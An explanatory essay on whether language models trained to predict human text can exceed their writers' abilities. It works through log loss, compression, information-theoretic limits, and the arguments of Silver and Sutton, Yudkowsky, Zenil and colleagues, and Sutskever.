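# Can next-token prediction on human text produce superhuman skills?

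## What next-token prediction optimises, and what superhuman can mean

A large language model is a computer program that takes text as input and outputs a probability for each piece of text that might come next. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, including books, web pages, encyclopaedia articles and program code. People wrote most of this text, and the model's only task at this stage is to predict it. Researchers disagree about whether such training can give a model skills that the writers did not have, and they have argued the question using theorems about information, ideas from cryptography and experiments. Part of the disagreement is verbal, because "information" has several technical meanings, "superhuman" has several loose ones, and the systems that people use every day have had more training than prediction alone.

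### Log loss

Next-token prediction means training a model to assign probabilities to the next token (a word or fragment of a word), given the text before it. At every position in the training text, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to slightly raise the probability the model gives to the token the writer used.

Training minimises the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms the loss is measured in bits, so a token given probability 1/2 has a loss of one bit, a token given 1/4 has a loss of two, and a token given 1/1024 has a loss of ten. The loss is zero if the model gave the token probability 1, and infinite if it gave the token probability 0. The formula has no term for whether a sentence is true or a chess move is good, so when the writer blundered,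 the loss is lower the more probability the model gave to the blunder.

For example, a source might emit three symbols, A, I and X, each independently of the ones before, with A appearing half the time and I and X a quarter of the time each. A model with exactly these probabilities has a loss of one bit on every A and two bits on every I or X, which averages 1.5 bits per symbol. A model that treats the three symbols as equally likely has a loss of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, every time. A model that wrongly gives X a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/4 averages 1.75 bits. Training can reduce the average loss to 1.5 bits but no further, because no set of probabilities gives a lower average loss than the true ones.

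### Prediction as compression

The bits in this example are also bits of storage. If we write A as 0, I as 10 and X as 11, the string AIXA becomes 010110, which has six binary digits, equal to the sum of the four symbols' log losses. The digits need no separators because no code word is the beginning of another.

Real models give probabilities such as 0.45, which do not correspond to a whole number of binary digits. Arithmetic coding avoids this problem by encoding the entire message as one number between 0 and 1. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) works through the string AIXI. The model gives the opening A a probability of 0.45, so the encoder keeps the interval from 0 to 0.45. After an A, the model gives I a probability of 0.6, so the encoder keeps the matching 60% of that interval, from 0.09 to 0.36. The width is now 0.27, which is 0.45 times 0.6. Each further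 letter narrows the interval in the same way, and the encoder finally outputs enough binary digits to pick out a number inside it, in this case 0101010. A receiver with the same model can retrace the steps and recover the letters. Likelier messages end in wider intervals, which take fewer digits to pick out.

For a text of n tokens the length of the code therefore comes very close to the summed log loss, which *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives as

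Σ −log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over i from 1 to n.

Dividing this by n gives the average number of bits per token. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) points out that one can therefore calculate from a model's loss alone how well it would compress a file, without building the encoder. Conversely, any compression program can be used as a predictor. One measures how many bits the compressed file grows by when each possible next symbol is added, and gives higher probability to the symbols that add fewer bits.

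The idea predates language models. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon had a person guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter and wrote down only the letters the person got wrong. He argued that an identical twin, who would make the same guesses at the same points, could restore the passage from that record. In arithmetic coding, a second copy of the model does the twin's job by making the same predictions. Shannon also estimated the average number of bits needed per letter as the predictor uses more information about the language: 4.7 if all 26 letters are treated as equally likely, 4.14 with letter frequencies, 3.56 with how often each letter follows another, about 2.6 with word frequencies, and roughly one with up to 100 preceding letters. The last reduction depends on grammar, phrasing and subject matter, which is the basic reason to expect that a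 very low log loss requires more than a table of word counts.

Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to compress the first billion bytes of an English Wikipedia dump to 8.3% of their original size. Gzip, a common compression program, reduced them to 32.3%. Two things make Chinchilla's result look better than it is. Its training data included Wikipedia, so some of the result may be memory. The 8.3% also leaves out the model itself, whose parameters take up 140 billion bytes, and including them would make the compressed file about 140 times larger than the original text. More surprisingly, Chinchilla was trained on text but compressed patches of photographs to less than half their size, while PNG, a format designed for images, reduced them to 58.5%. The model had learned to find regularities that were not specific to prose, though compressing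 a photograph well is still some way short of a skill that no writer had.

A simple training objective does not determine what mechanism a model learns. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares next-token prediction with evolution, which shaped the human brain for reproduction without making people think about reproduction when they do sums. The essay's example from a real model is Anthropic's analysis of how its model Claude predicts the end of a line of text. Claude represents its position in the line as a point on a helix in a six-dimensional space, and compares positions by rotating the helix. The comparison with evolution is fair, but it does not show that the mechanism a model learns will be powerful.

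### Entropy, mutual information and Kolmogorov complexity

Three measures of information recur throughout the dispute. The Shannon entropy of a source is the average number of bits per outcome that the best possible code needs:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ 1/p(x).

For the source of As, Is and Xs it is 1.5 bits, the floor that no model could get under.

Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one thing that comes from learning another:

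I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y | X) is the entropy that Y still has, on average, once X is known. In English spelling a q leaves almost no uncertainty about the next letter, whereas an e leaves a good deal, and the mutual information between neighbouring letters averages over all such cases. The data processing inequality, on which the case for a ceiling leans, is a theorem about this quantity: processing data cannot increase its Shannon information about the source it came from.

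Both of these belong to probability distributions. Kolmogorov complexity belongs to a single string, and is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, however long the program runs:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x },

where U is a fixed general-purpose computer. The first million binary digits of π have low complexity, since a short program prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because nothing shorter than the list itself will reproduce it. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, show how far the two notions can diverge. A source that only ever sends one of two messages has an entropy of at most one bit, yet each message may be a book of any complexity one likes. For sources that are themselves simple to describe, on the other hand, the average Kolmogorov complexity of the outcomes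 comes out close to the entropy. There is also a practical drawback, which is that no program can compute K for arbitrary strings.

### Readers with and without limits

None of the three formulas includes computation time. They describe data as it would appear to an unbounded observer, a reader with unlimited time and memory. A bounded observer is a reader or learner limited to a stated amount of computation. Every person and every language model is a bounded observer.

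An observer with unlimited computation could read a long letter in a modern cipher without the key, by trying every possible key and discarding those that produce gibberish. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) takes encryption as a central case. It argues that an encrypted message is random to an observer with limited computation, and that a measure of information that ignores this does not describe that observer's situation. The claim assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Cryptographers generally accept this assumption, but nobody has proved it.

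Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) separates two reasons why a cipher may be hard to break. One part of the theory assumes an enemy with "unlimited time and manpower", and another deals with the work needed to find a solution. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for another, which allows about 4 × 10²⁶ keys. Someone who has intercepted 15 letters will usually find many messages that fit about equally well, and no amount of work can decide among them, because the intercepted text doesn't contain enough information. From about 30 letters on, there is essentially one solution, and finding it is only a matter of work. Simple substitution takes little enough work to be used in newspaper puzzles, but a modern cipher takes far more than anyone can do. Entropy and mutual information reflect a lack of information but not a lack of computation.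 Much of the argument about language models is about which of the two limits the model.

### Three meanings of "superhuman"

A model shows superhuman prediction if its log loss on human text is lower than people's when they predict the same text. It shows transcendence on a task if it scores higher than every person or program that produced its training data. It shows superhuman performance, in the sense most people have in mind, if it does the task better than any human can.

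A model trained on the games of club chess players might beat all of them and still lose to a grandmaster, which would be transcendence without superhuman performance. The gap between the two is narrower for a model trained on much of the written record, because the writers include many of the world's best mathematicians and programmers. Some gap remains because experts leave much of what they can do unwritten.

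The dispute is mostly about transcendence and superhuman performance. People do not practise guessing the next token, and a model might outdo them at it just by knowing exactly how often one phrase follows another. Good prediction also does not automatically lead to good work. Delétang and colleagues note that theory offers no strong guarantee that a model which compresses well will also write well, because a model generating text has to continue from its own output, and small errors build up.

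### Pretraining and post-training

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Post-training is everything developers do to the model afterwards. They may train it further on selected examples of good answers, or reward it for answers that human raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They may also use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as solving mathematics problems with known solutions or writing programs that must pass a set of tests.

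Whether prediction can produce skills beyond those of the people who wrote the text is a question about pretraining, but the systems the public uses have also been trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards whatever works, including methods that appear nowhere in the training text, so a remarkable result from a finished system does not by itself show what prediction contributed. The extreme case is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that, as Finzi and colleagues describe it, became superhuman by learning from the rules of the game and its own play, with no human data. Few people therefore doubt that machine learning can produce a program that outperforms every human at some task, but there is doubt about whether predicting human text can do so with the computing power that anyone will actually have.

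### The four views

Some hold that human text limits what a model can learn from it, because a perfect predictor of human writing would reproduce what the writers do, including their mistakes, and could not contain more than they put into the text. Others hold that predicting people can demand more than people can do, because a writer can produce a text using any method and any facts available, while a predictor has to work out its contents before seeing them. Finzi and colleagues argue that the information in data depends on the observer's compute, so a learner with limited computation can extract more structure from the data (which they measure as "epiplexity") than the process that generated the data contained. Still others accept that perfect prediction might well require superhuman abilities, but hold that finite compute will keep a model of realistic size from ever coming close to perfect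 prediction in the cases that require them. Such a model would instead learn regularities that need less compute.

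## The view that human text sets the ceiling

Some people argue that a model trained to predict human text can't become more skilled than the people who wrote it, because a perfect predictor would repeat their mistakes along with their knowledge.

Silver and Sutton (2025) suggest in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that a system trained on the thoughts and expert answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits that inhabit things. It might have reasoned in terms of God if trained on writings from 1,000 years ago, Newton's mechanics if from 300 years ago, and quantum mechanics if from 50 years ago. People moved from each way of thinking to the next by making hypotheses and testing them against the world, which a system that only imitates cannot do.

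Three arguments can make this intuition more precise. People often conflate them, but each limits a different quantity, and each needs a further assumption to apply to skill.

### The data processing inequality

Let W be some fact about the world, T the training text and M the trained model. The world affects the text through the people who observed it and wrote about it. The text then determines the model, apart from chance events in training such as the order of the documents. We can write this as a chain,

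W → T → M,

which means that someone who already has T learns nothing more about W by looking at M. The data processing inequality is the theorem that in any such chain

I(W; M) ≤ I(W; T).

The proof takes a few lines. Mutual information is symmetric, so we can write it as the reduction in uncertainty about W:

I(W; M) = H(W) − H(W | M)
≤ H(W) − H(W | M, T)
= H(W) − H(W | T)
= I(W; T).

The second line holds because learning T in addition to M cannot, on average, increase uncertainty about W. The third line holds because M adds no information about W once T is known.

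Suppose someone rolls a fair die and reports only whether the number was odd or even. The roll has an entropy of log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, and the report supplies one bit, leaving about 1.58 bits of uncertainty. A reader of the report can guess the number correctly one time in three, and neither further thought nor tossing coins will improve those odds. The version of the theorem used in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) allows the learner background knowledge, which counts towards the limit, and its own source of random numbers, which does not change the limit.

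*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild, 2026) applies the theorem to the numerical records that businesses and hospitals run on. For example, an insurer's analyst looks at a table of how claims grew over several years and writes that the development was adverse. The sentence tells the reader that claims went badly but leaves out the figures, and a model trained only on such sentences cannot recover them. The paper also cites experiments in which people tried to match wines to other people's descriptions of them. Both experienced tasters and novices often did little better than chance.

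They also derive a minimum rate of error. If a question has m possible answers (at least three), and the description leaves η bits of uncertainty about the right one, then any model that works from the description errs with a probability of at least

(η − 1) / log₂(m − 1).

For the die, m is 6 and η is 1.58, so the formula gives an error rate of at least 25%. The true minimum is 67%, so the bound is loose, and it tells us nothing when η is one bit or less. It is still of interest because it doesn't depend on the size of the model or the amount of training. All three authors list a company, Duo Dimensio, as an affiliation, and the paper promotes a rival class of model trained directly on numerical records. That does not affect the mathematics, though it may affect how widely they apply it. They accept, for instance, that a user can paste the table itself into the model's input, so the model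 no longer has to rely on a description of it. They reply that real records are too large for this and that a model trained on prose will handle them badly, but these are empirical claims and not part of the theorem.

The theorem limits I(W; M), the average number of bits by which the model reduces uncertainty about W. The limit is set by what all the writers together put into the training text, rather than by what the best-informed of them knew. This implies a ceiling on skill only if doing a task better than the writers requires information about the world that their text does not carry. That assumption is easy to believe for identifying a wine or pricing an insurance policy, but less obvious for proving a theorem from axioms already in the text.

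### The algorithmic version

Mutual information needs a probability distribution over the ways the world might have been, and someone might object that there is only one world and one body of text. A similar limit holds without probabilities. For any string x and any computable function f,

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

where K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f, and c is a constant that depends only on the choice of computer. The proof is a recipe for building a program. Take the shortest program that prints x and the shortest program that computes f, and put in front of them a fixed set of instructions, of length c, to run the one and feed its output to the other. (The programs must be written so that the computer can tell where each ends, as with the code words for A, I and X.) The result is a program that prints f(x). The shortest such program may be shorter still,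 but it cannot be longer.

For a language model, x is the training text, f is the training procedure and f(x) is the list of trained parameters. If the code for the training procedure takes up 100 kilobytes, K(f) is at most about 800,000 bits, which is very little compared with a large library of text. Any truly random numbers that the procedure uses count as part of the input. Apart from what those numbers add, the trained model contains hardly more algorithmic information than the text it came from, no matter how much computation the training used.

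The formula concerns the total amount of information in the model. Related results by the mathematician Leonid Levin concern the information the model has about something outside it. Zenil and colleagues describe these results as the algorithmic counterpart of the data processing inequality, meaning that under the theorems' conditions, computation cannot systematically create algorithmic information that its inputs lacked.

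The inequality limits only the length of the model's shortest description. Methods for solving equations and the spellings of a million surnames both add to that length, and a large body of text contains plenty of both kinds of information. The inequality limits skill only if a more skilful system must have a longer shortest description than the text and the training code have together. AlphaZero is evidence against that assumption, because it became highly skilled with little more than the rules of its games as input.

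### The imitation argument

The remaining argument is about what the training rewards, and it would apply even if the answer to every question appeared somewhere in the text.

Let P be the distribution from which the text comes and Q the distribution that the model assigns. The expected log loss splits into two parts:

E[−log₂ Q(X)] = H(P) + D(P‖Q), where D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)).

The writers determine the entropy H(P), so training can reduce only the second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This term is never negative. Since ln u is at most u − 1 for every positive u, the sum of P(x) ln (Q(x)/P(x)) is at most the sum of Q(x) − P(x), which is at most zero. The divergence is the negative of the first sum, and it is zero only when Q equals P. The source of As, Is and Xs had an entropy of 1.5 bits, and the model that wrongly favoured X had a loss of 1.75 bits, so its divergence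 was 0.25 bits.

At each position in a text, the ideal model gives each possible next token the probability with which the writers would have used it after those words. Suppose 70% of the people who write down a certain question follow it with the right answer, and 30% with the same wrong answer. The ideal model then gives the right answer a probability of 0.7, and its average loss is 0.88 bits. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 0.99 would have an average loss of about 2.0 bits, so log loss penalises a model for being right more often than the people it predicts.

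Developers can change the target distribution by choosing the training text. If they delete two thirds of the wrong answers, the ideal model gives the right one a probability of 0.875. Zenil and colleagues treat all such filtering and reweighting as replacing P with another distribution, which the ideal model then matches just as closely. The improvement comes from the choice of which answers to delete, and log loss doesn't determine that choice.

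Zenil and colleagues apply the same identity to a model trained on text written by an earlier model. If the new model is trained only to predict what the old one writes, it can at best equal the old one. In practice it learns from a finite sample and will drift away from its predecessor, but nothing makes the drift an improvement. They also work out a very simple case, where each generation consists of the frequencies found in N random draws from the one before. Diversity, measured as the probability that two draws differ, is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N each generation. With 100 draws, about 37% of it is left after 100 generations. This calculation describes repeated sampling, and they do not offer it as a law about neural networks.

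Mixing in outside text changes the outcome, even if the amount shrinks with each generation. In another of their calculations, each generation is a weighted average of the previous one and a fixed outside distribution. If the outside share falls as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the model converges on the outside distribution. If it falls as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the original difference between the two never disappears. When the outside distribution is human writing, the model can at best converge on human writing.

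The imitation argument rests on the result that H(P) is the lowest possible expected loss and that only a copy of P attains it. This result applies to perfect training of a model that can represent P exactly. An imperfectly trained model will differ from the writers, for better or worse. To reach a conclusion about skill, the argument also assumes that people sample answers from the model's distribution without altering it, so that its answers are as good as the writers' answers to the same question. This assumption matters because someone who always took the most probable answer in the example above would be right every time.

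### Silver and Sutton on experience

Silver and Sutton are the best-known researchers who argue that human data holds AI back. Both made their names in reinforcement learning. Sutton helped found the field and won the Turing Award, and Silver was central to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players in 2016. In their essay, they grant that imitation reproduces many human abilities "to a competent level", but argue that imitation alone has not led to superhuman intelligence across many important tasks and "likely cannot".

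One reason they give is that most of the high-quality data that could still improve a strong system has been used or soon will be. They add that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", but give no figures at that point in the essay. Another reason is that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond what people currently understand, so existing data cannot contain them. But theorems differ from discoveries that depend on new observations. A text from before the telescope contains no observations of Jupiter's moons, and the data processing inequality explains why no reader could have extracted them. A new theorem follows from axioms that mathematicians wrote down long ago. Gauss proved in 1796 that a ruler and compass suffice to draw a regular polygon with 17 sides, without contradicting or adding to Euclid's postulates. If a model trained on earlier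 geometry could not have found this, it would have to be because the model was imitating geometers who had not found it.

Silver and Sutton extend their criticism to some kinds of post-training. When human experts rate a system's answers before anyone has tried them out, the system cannot learn strategies that the experts undervalue. They call this limit an "impenetrable ceiling". Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, illustrates it with a move from AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Expert commentators were sure the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be a key to winning the game. Human raters like those used for language models might have marked it down.

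"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes that systems instead learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. Rewards would be based on measurements, such as exam results for a system that teaches languages or tensile strength for one that designs materials. The essay's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by trial and error, using a proof-checking system to determine which were valid. This example supports the case for learning from checked attempts, but it also shows that human data was useful at the start, and the essay does not argue that such data is worthless.

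Silver has since become more definite. The abstract of his November 2025 Cambridge talk, *The Era of Experience*, calls the move from human data to experience "inevitable". In early 2026 he left DeepMind for his own company, Ineffable Intelligence. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April and is committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning. The funding reflects investors' confidence in Silver, and the company's results will test his method. If they show that experience is enough to produce superhuman skill, that alone would not show that prediction cannot produce it.

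Sutton made a more basic objection on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he complained that language models have "no ground truth" and described trying things and seeing what works as the method that scales. He thinks a mind needs a goal and must keep learning all the time, whereas a language model learns in a separate phase and then stops. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* is an investor's summary of an interview with Sutton and his former student, with whom he founded the company Oak Lab. According to the summary, Sutton puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, and both men consider synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is vastly more complex than any system or simulator, so any fixed approximation has to be corrected continually. This objection would apply equally to a model trained once on perfect data and to one trained on human writing.

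Researchers disagree about this. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, is among those looking for approaches beyond today's language models, but that some researchers at DeepMind and many at Anthropic and OpenAI still expect such models to advance much further.

### Lossy compressors and what more computation can do

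The title of the paper by Zenil and colleagues suggests a flat denial that language models can exceed their data. The argument inside is narrower. It is directed at the claim that training on log loss approximates Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data so far. Each program p of length |p| gets a weight of 2^(−|p|), so that a string x has the total weight

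m(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p that output x.

Solomonoff induction gives the most weight to short programs, so it would tend to find a short rule behind a sequence, if one exists, and could then continue the sequence correctly far beyond what it had seen. No computer can carry out the method exactly. Zenil and colleagues point out that log loss has no such weighting and rewards agreement with the supplied distribution, whatever produced it. More computation brings a model closer to that same distribution. They argue that low log loss does not guarantee that a neural network has learned something like Solomonoff induction, but they do not claim that a network could never learn it.

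They also tested 26 language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on sequences of digits produced by a set of 177,591 programs, and recorded the probabilities the models assigned to each next digit. They compared the models with a simple code that ignores the programs' lengths. A predictor that mixes many methods and gives this code a weight of one tenth always assigns a sequence at least a tenth of the probability the code does, so its total loss never exceeds the code's by more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. After 24 digits, the best language model's total loss exceeded the code's by 4.5 bits, the median model's by 36.5 and the worst model's by 128. Over 256 digits, the excess levelled off at 7 to 13 bits for the three best models, as it would for a mixture that gave the code a smaller weight, but kept growing for others. This is fair evidence that models of this size don't predict bare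 digits as a well-designed mixture of programs would, but weak evidence about larger models or about what any of them can do with mathematics written in the ordinary way.

On the data processing inequality itself, the paper makes a concession that matters for everything that follows. Suppose that one of eight boxes contains a prize, with each equally likely, and that a learner may open only b of them. The full set of boxes determines the position of the prize, which is worth three bits. With n boxes, the learner obtains on average

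log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) log₂ (n − b)

bits. For eight boxes this is zero if the learner opens none, about 0.54 after one, two after four, and the full three after seven, since the last box can then hold no surprise. The contents of the boxes never changed, and neither did the limit. The learner simply got at more of what was there.

Zenil and colleagues generalize the point by defining the accessible information at a given budget as the most that any procedure within that budget can extract about the mechanism behind the data. A larger budget never lowers this quantity and may raise it, up to the limit that the data processing inequality sets. In one of their examples, the factors of a large number are implicit in it, but finding them may take a great deal of computation. Zenil and colleagues conclude that the inequality cannot be used to choose between a language model, a theorem prover and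 a program that searches for other programs if all three work from the same evidence. Their case against pure next-token training therefore rests on the imitation argument, and they exempt from that argument systems that propose hypotheses and test them against something independent, such as a proof checker or an experiment. They name Fable and Astra, two systems from leading AI developers, as better candidates for this than purely statistical language models, though still limited ones.

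## The view that predicting people can demand more than people can do

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting the next word of every text on the internet can take more intelligence than even the smartest of the writers has. People may have looked up, measured or invented what they wrote, or worked on it for days, so predicting it can take more intelligence than writing it did.

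Some well-informed people do hold the view Yudkowsky was attacking. One reader of his post reported hearing skilled Google engineers say that even huge networks must stop at human level because the internet is at human level. The engineers changed their minds when the reader gave them one of his examples.

### Primes and their product

Yudkowsky uses a hypothetical list of numbers on a web page to show that a text can be much harder to predict than to write. Each entry gives the product of two prime numbers, then the first prime, then the second.

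We can measure the difference in bits. Let the primes p and q be random 512-bit primes, meaning that each takes 512 binary digits to write. About one in 355 numbers of this size is prime, which leaves roughly 2^502.5 of them, so each prime carries about 502.5 bits and the pair carries 1,005. The cost of predicting the three numbers depends on their order and on what the predictor can compute:

| Order on the page | Unbounded observer | Predictor that cannot factor |
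|---|---|---|
| p, q, product | 502.5 + 502.5 + 0 = 1,005 bits | 502.5 + 502.5 + 0 = 1,005 bits |
| product, p, q | 1,004 + 1 + 0 = 1,005 bits | about 1,020 + 502 + 0 = 1,522 bits |

If the primes come first, neither predictor has any loss on the product, because both can multiply. If the product comes first, the unbounded observer factors it and then needs only one bit to learn which prime the writer put first. A predictor that cannot factor has slightly higher loss on the product, because it cannot tell most numbers of that size from products of two large primes. Its loss on the first prime is then almost as high as it would be without the product. It has no loss on the second prime, because it can divide.

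The difference is roughly 500 bits, and it comes entirely from a lack of computation. The writer only had to find two primes and multiply them, which takes a home computer less than a second. Nobody has published a fast method for factoring numbers this large on an ordinary computer, though nobody has proved that there isn't one. The data processing inequality does not rule out a better prediction here, because the product already determines both primes. (Finzi and colleagues prove a general theorem about order and one-way functions.)

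Yudkowsky doesn't expect a language model to factor large numbers. He uses factoring to illustrate that predicting text can be harder than writing it, and he makes the same point with hash functions. These turn any text into a short string, and cryptographers believe they can't feasibly be reversed. Anyone can write a page of hashes, each followed by its original text, by choosing the texts first. But a model would have to reverse the hash function to predict the text that follows each hash.

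He concludes that predictors have a harder task than generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce examples that a second network cannot tell from real ones, because a GAN could choose the texts first and then compute their hashes, as a person would. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that a GAN that has to complete a given text has an even harder task than a predictor. Such a GAN would receive the hash and have to find a text that matched it, whereas a predictor that cannot do this only has a higher loss.

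### Causes, errors and made-up words

Very little of the internet consists of primes and hashes, so the argument depends on more ordinary cases. Yudkowsky mentions news stories about what happened on a given day and the results sections of scientific papers. The scientists ran the experiment and wrote down the outcome, but a predictor has to anticipate it from the introduction and methods.

These cases mix the two limits that Shannon separated. A sufficiently good chemist could predict an outcome that follows from known chemistry, so a predictor can lower its loss there by becoming a better chemist than the people who wrote the paper. Better chemistry doesn't help when the outcome depends on a quantity that nobody had measured, because no reader could predict it, however intelligent.

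Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer janus, states the idea more generally. According to janus, the limit on what a learner could extract is "the conditional structure of the universe implicated by their sum", meaning everything the texts together reveal about how one thing depends on another, rather than the ability of the most capable person in the data. For example, in 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, to thick blood, while others reported that fish oil thins blood. The two sets of papers hardly cited each other. Swanson combined their findings and suggested fish oil as a treatment, a connection that was already in the literature but that nobody had made. janus adds that extracting such knowledge may not be trivial.

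Yudkowsky also answers the claim that a perfect predictor would repeat people's mistakes. He compares the predictor to an actress who knows a character well enough to foresee their errors. She makes the same errors when she plays the character, but that doesn't make her as error-prone as the character. Suppose a schoolchild always forgets to carry when adding, and writes that 47 + 38 = 75. A predictor that has seen the child's earlier sums should give 75 a high probability, but it might still be able to work out that the right answer is 85. On this view, the imitation argument is about what a model writes in a particular role, and is little evidence of what the model can do.

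Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, raised the main objection to the post in a reply. He thinks the point about errors is weaker than it looks. If an error is systematic, the easiest way to predict it is often to go through the process that produced it. A model could predict the child's sums by adding without carrying, and would not need to know the right answers. If an error is random, the model can't predict it, just as it can't predict lottery numbers.

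The two also disagree about an example in which someone makes up the words "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has read the speaker's entire social media history and gives "mongo" a probability of 20% after the preceding words. Its loss on that word would be 2.3 bits, compared with about 23.5 bits for five letters that are all equally likely. The predictor would need a detailed model of the speaker's thoughts to do this, while the speaker could say anything. Yudkowsky stresses that current models cannot do this. Kulveit replies that such a mind would be far beyond superintelligence, and that any realistic system, however smart, would spend little effort on strings that look random. He considers the example misleading because it replaces a system that is moderately hard to understand with one that nobody can imagine.

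A more practical difference is time. People may spend hours or days on a text, but a language model performs a fixed number of steps to predict each token (Yudkowsky guesses about 200 for GPT-4). He says that a person can take an hour to write a rap battle, whereas the model would have to be clever enough to predict it as it went along. Several readers pointed out that people also improvise raps. The difference is real for a proof or an edited essay. Achieving low loss on these would require doing very quickly what took the writer a long time, but a model with a fixed number of steps may be unable to do that. A comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* quotes Cleo Nardo's distinction between the network, which computes one set of probabilities, and the system formed by running the network repeatedly on its own output. That system can carry out far longer computations, but in ordinary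 pretraining the model can't write out its working before it predicts the human writer's next word.

### Chess games with the result first

Another commenter, titotal, asked how well a model would play chess after training on every game played by humans and none played by computers. To predict a move by Magnus Carlsen, the model would need a brilliant understanding of chess, but it would be learning to play as humans do. titotal expected the chess program Stockfish to beat it easily.

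In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, Tom Shlomi replied to titotal that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. If the training data gives the winner of a game before the moves, a user can begin a new game by stating that White wins, and a good enough predictor should then choose moves that lead to a win. Shlomi thinks this could produce superhuman play. His more extreme case is text that lists the outputs of logical circuits before the inputs. He argues that a perfect predictor of such text could solve any problem whose solutions are quick to check, although he does not think any real system will manage this.

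The chess example is less conclusive than it sounds. Suppose that in some position 60% of White players choose move A and win half the time, while 40% choose move B and win three quarters of the time. A and B are then equally common among White's wins, since 0.6 × 0.5 and 0.4 × 0.75 are both 0.3. Telling the model that White won therefore raises the probability of the better move only from 40% to 50%. The effect is much larger if the other moves nearly always lose. But the model's estimate of which moves win still comes from games between people, which is close to titotal's answer that the model would be matching patterns in human games. Conditioning on success can clearly improve on the average player, but whether it would beat the best player depends on details that Shlomi leaves open.

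### Sutskever's detective novel and his imaginary person

Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, made a similar case in a March 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (Thompson, 2023), he describes a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and announces that the criminal's name comes next. Sutskever argues that a model must have understood the clues to predict the next word well.

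The writer of a detective novel can choose the culprit first and then plant clues that point to them. A reader has to work in the opposite direction, from the clues to the culprit, as with the primes. The example shows that a predictor may need an ability that the writer did not use. It doesn't show that a predictor needs an ability that no person has, because many readers solve detective novels.

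The reward for solving the mystery is also small. A model that considers eight suspects equally likely has a loss of three bits on the culprit's name. A model that has worked out the answer and gives it a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.15 bits, which is 2.85 bits lower. Over a novel of 100,000 words, a model could reduce its total loss by the same amount by improving its predictions by 0.00003 bits per word, perhaps by predicting the author's commas slightly better. This understates the total value of reasoning, which would help in many other places too, but it shows why a model could lower its loss for a long time without learning to solve mysteries.

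Sutskever's more general claim, as NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) reports it, is that a network trained on prediction learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". For example, he says, a network trained only on text can tell that red is closer to orange than to blue, although it has never seen anything. He says that information about colour leaks into text slowly, so a person, who hears perhaps a billion words in a lifetime, could not learn much about colour this way, but a network can read trillions. This is a fair reply to the view that text contains only what its writers meant to communicate, though a network still cannot recover from text what its writers did not record even indirectly.

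He also cites an early experiment at OpenAI, in which researchers trained a small network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. They found that one unit tracked whether a review was positive or negative, although nobody had labelled the reviews. Prediction had led the network to represent a cause of the text, though one that any human reader would notice. Later experiments test more directly whether prediction leads networks to represent hidden causes.

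The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Sutskever that next-token prediction might match human performance but not surpass it. Sutskever replied that one could ask a good enough network what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do, even if no such person exists. He argued that because the network has learned from ordinary people how thoughts, feelings and ideas lead to behaviour, it should be able to extrapolate to someone with greater mental ability than anyone in the data. He thinks this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

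Sutskever's argument depends on how well the network generalizes beyond its training data. Ordinary people have written a great deal about imaginary geniuses, and the ideal predictor of that text would continue it as those writers did, with speeches that sound brilliant but contain nothing new. For Sutskever's argument to work, the network would have to answer as the genius really would. Low training loss doesn't determine how it would answer a question that never appears in the data.

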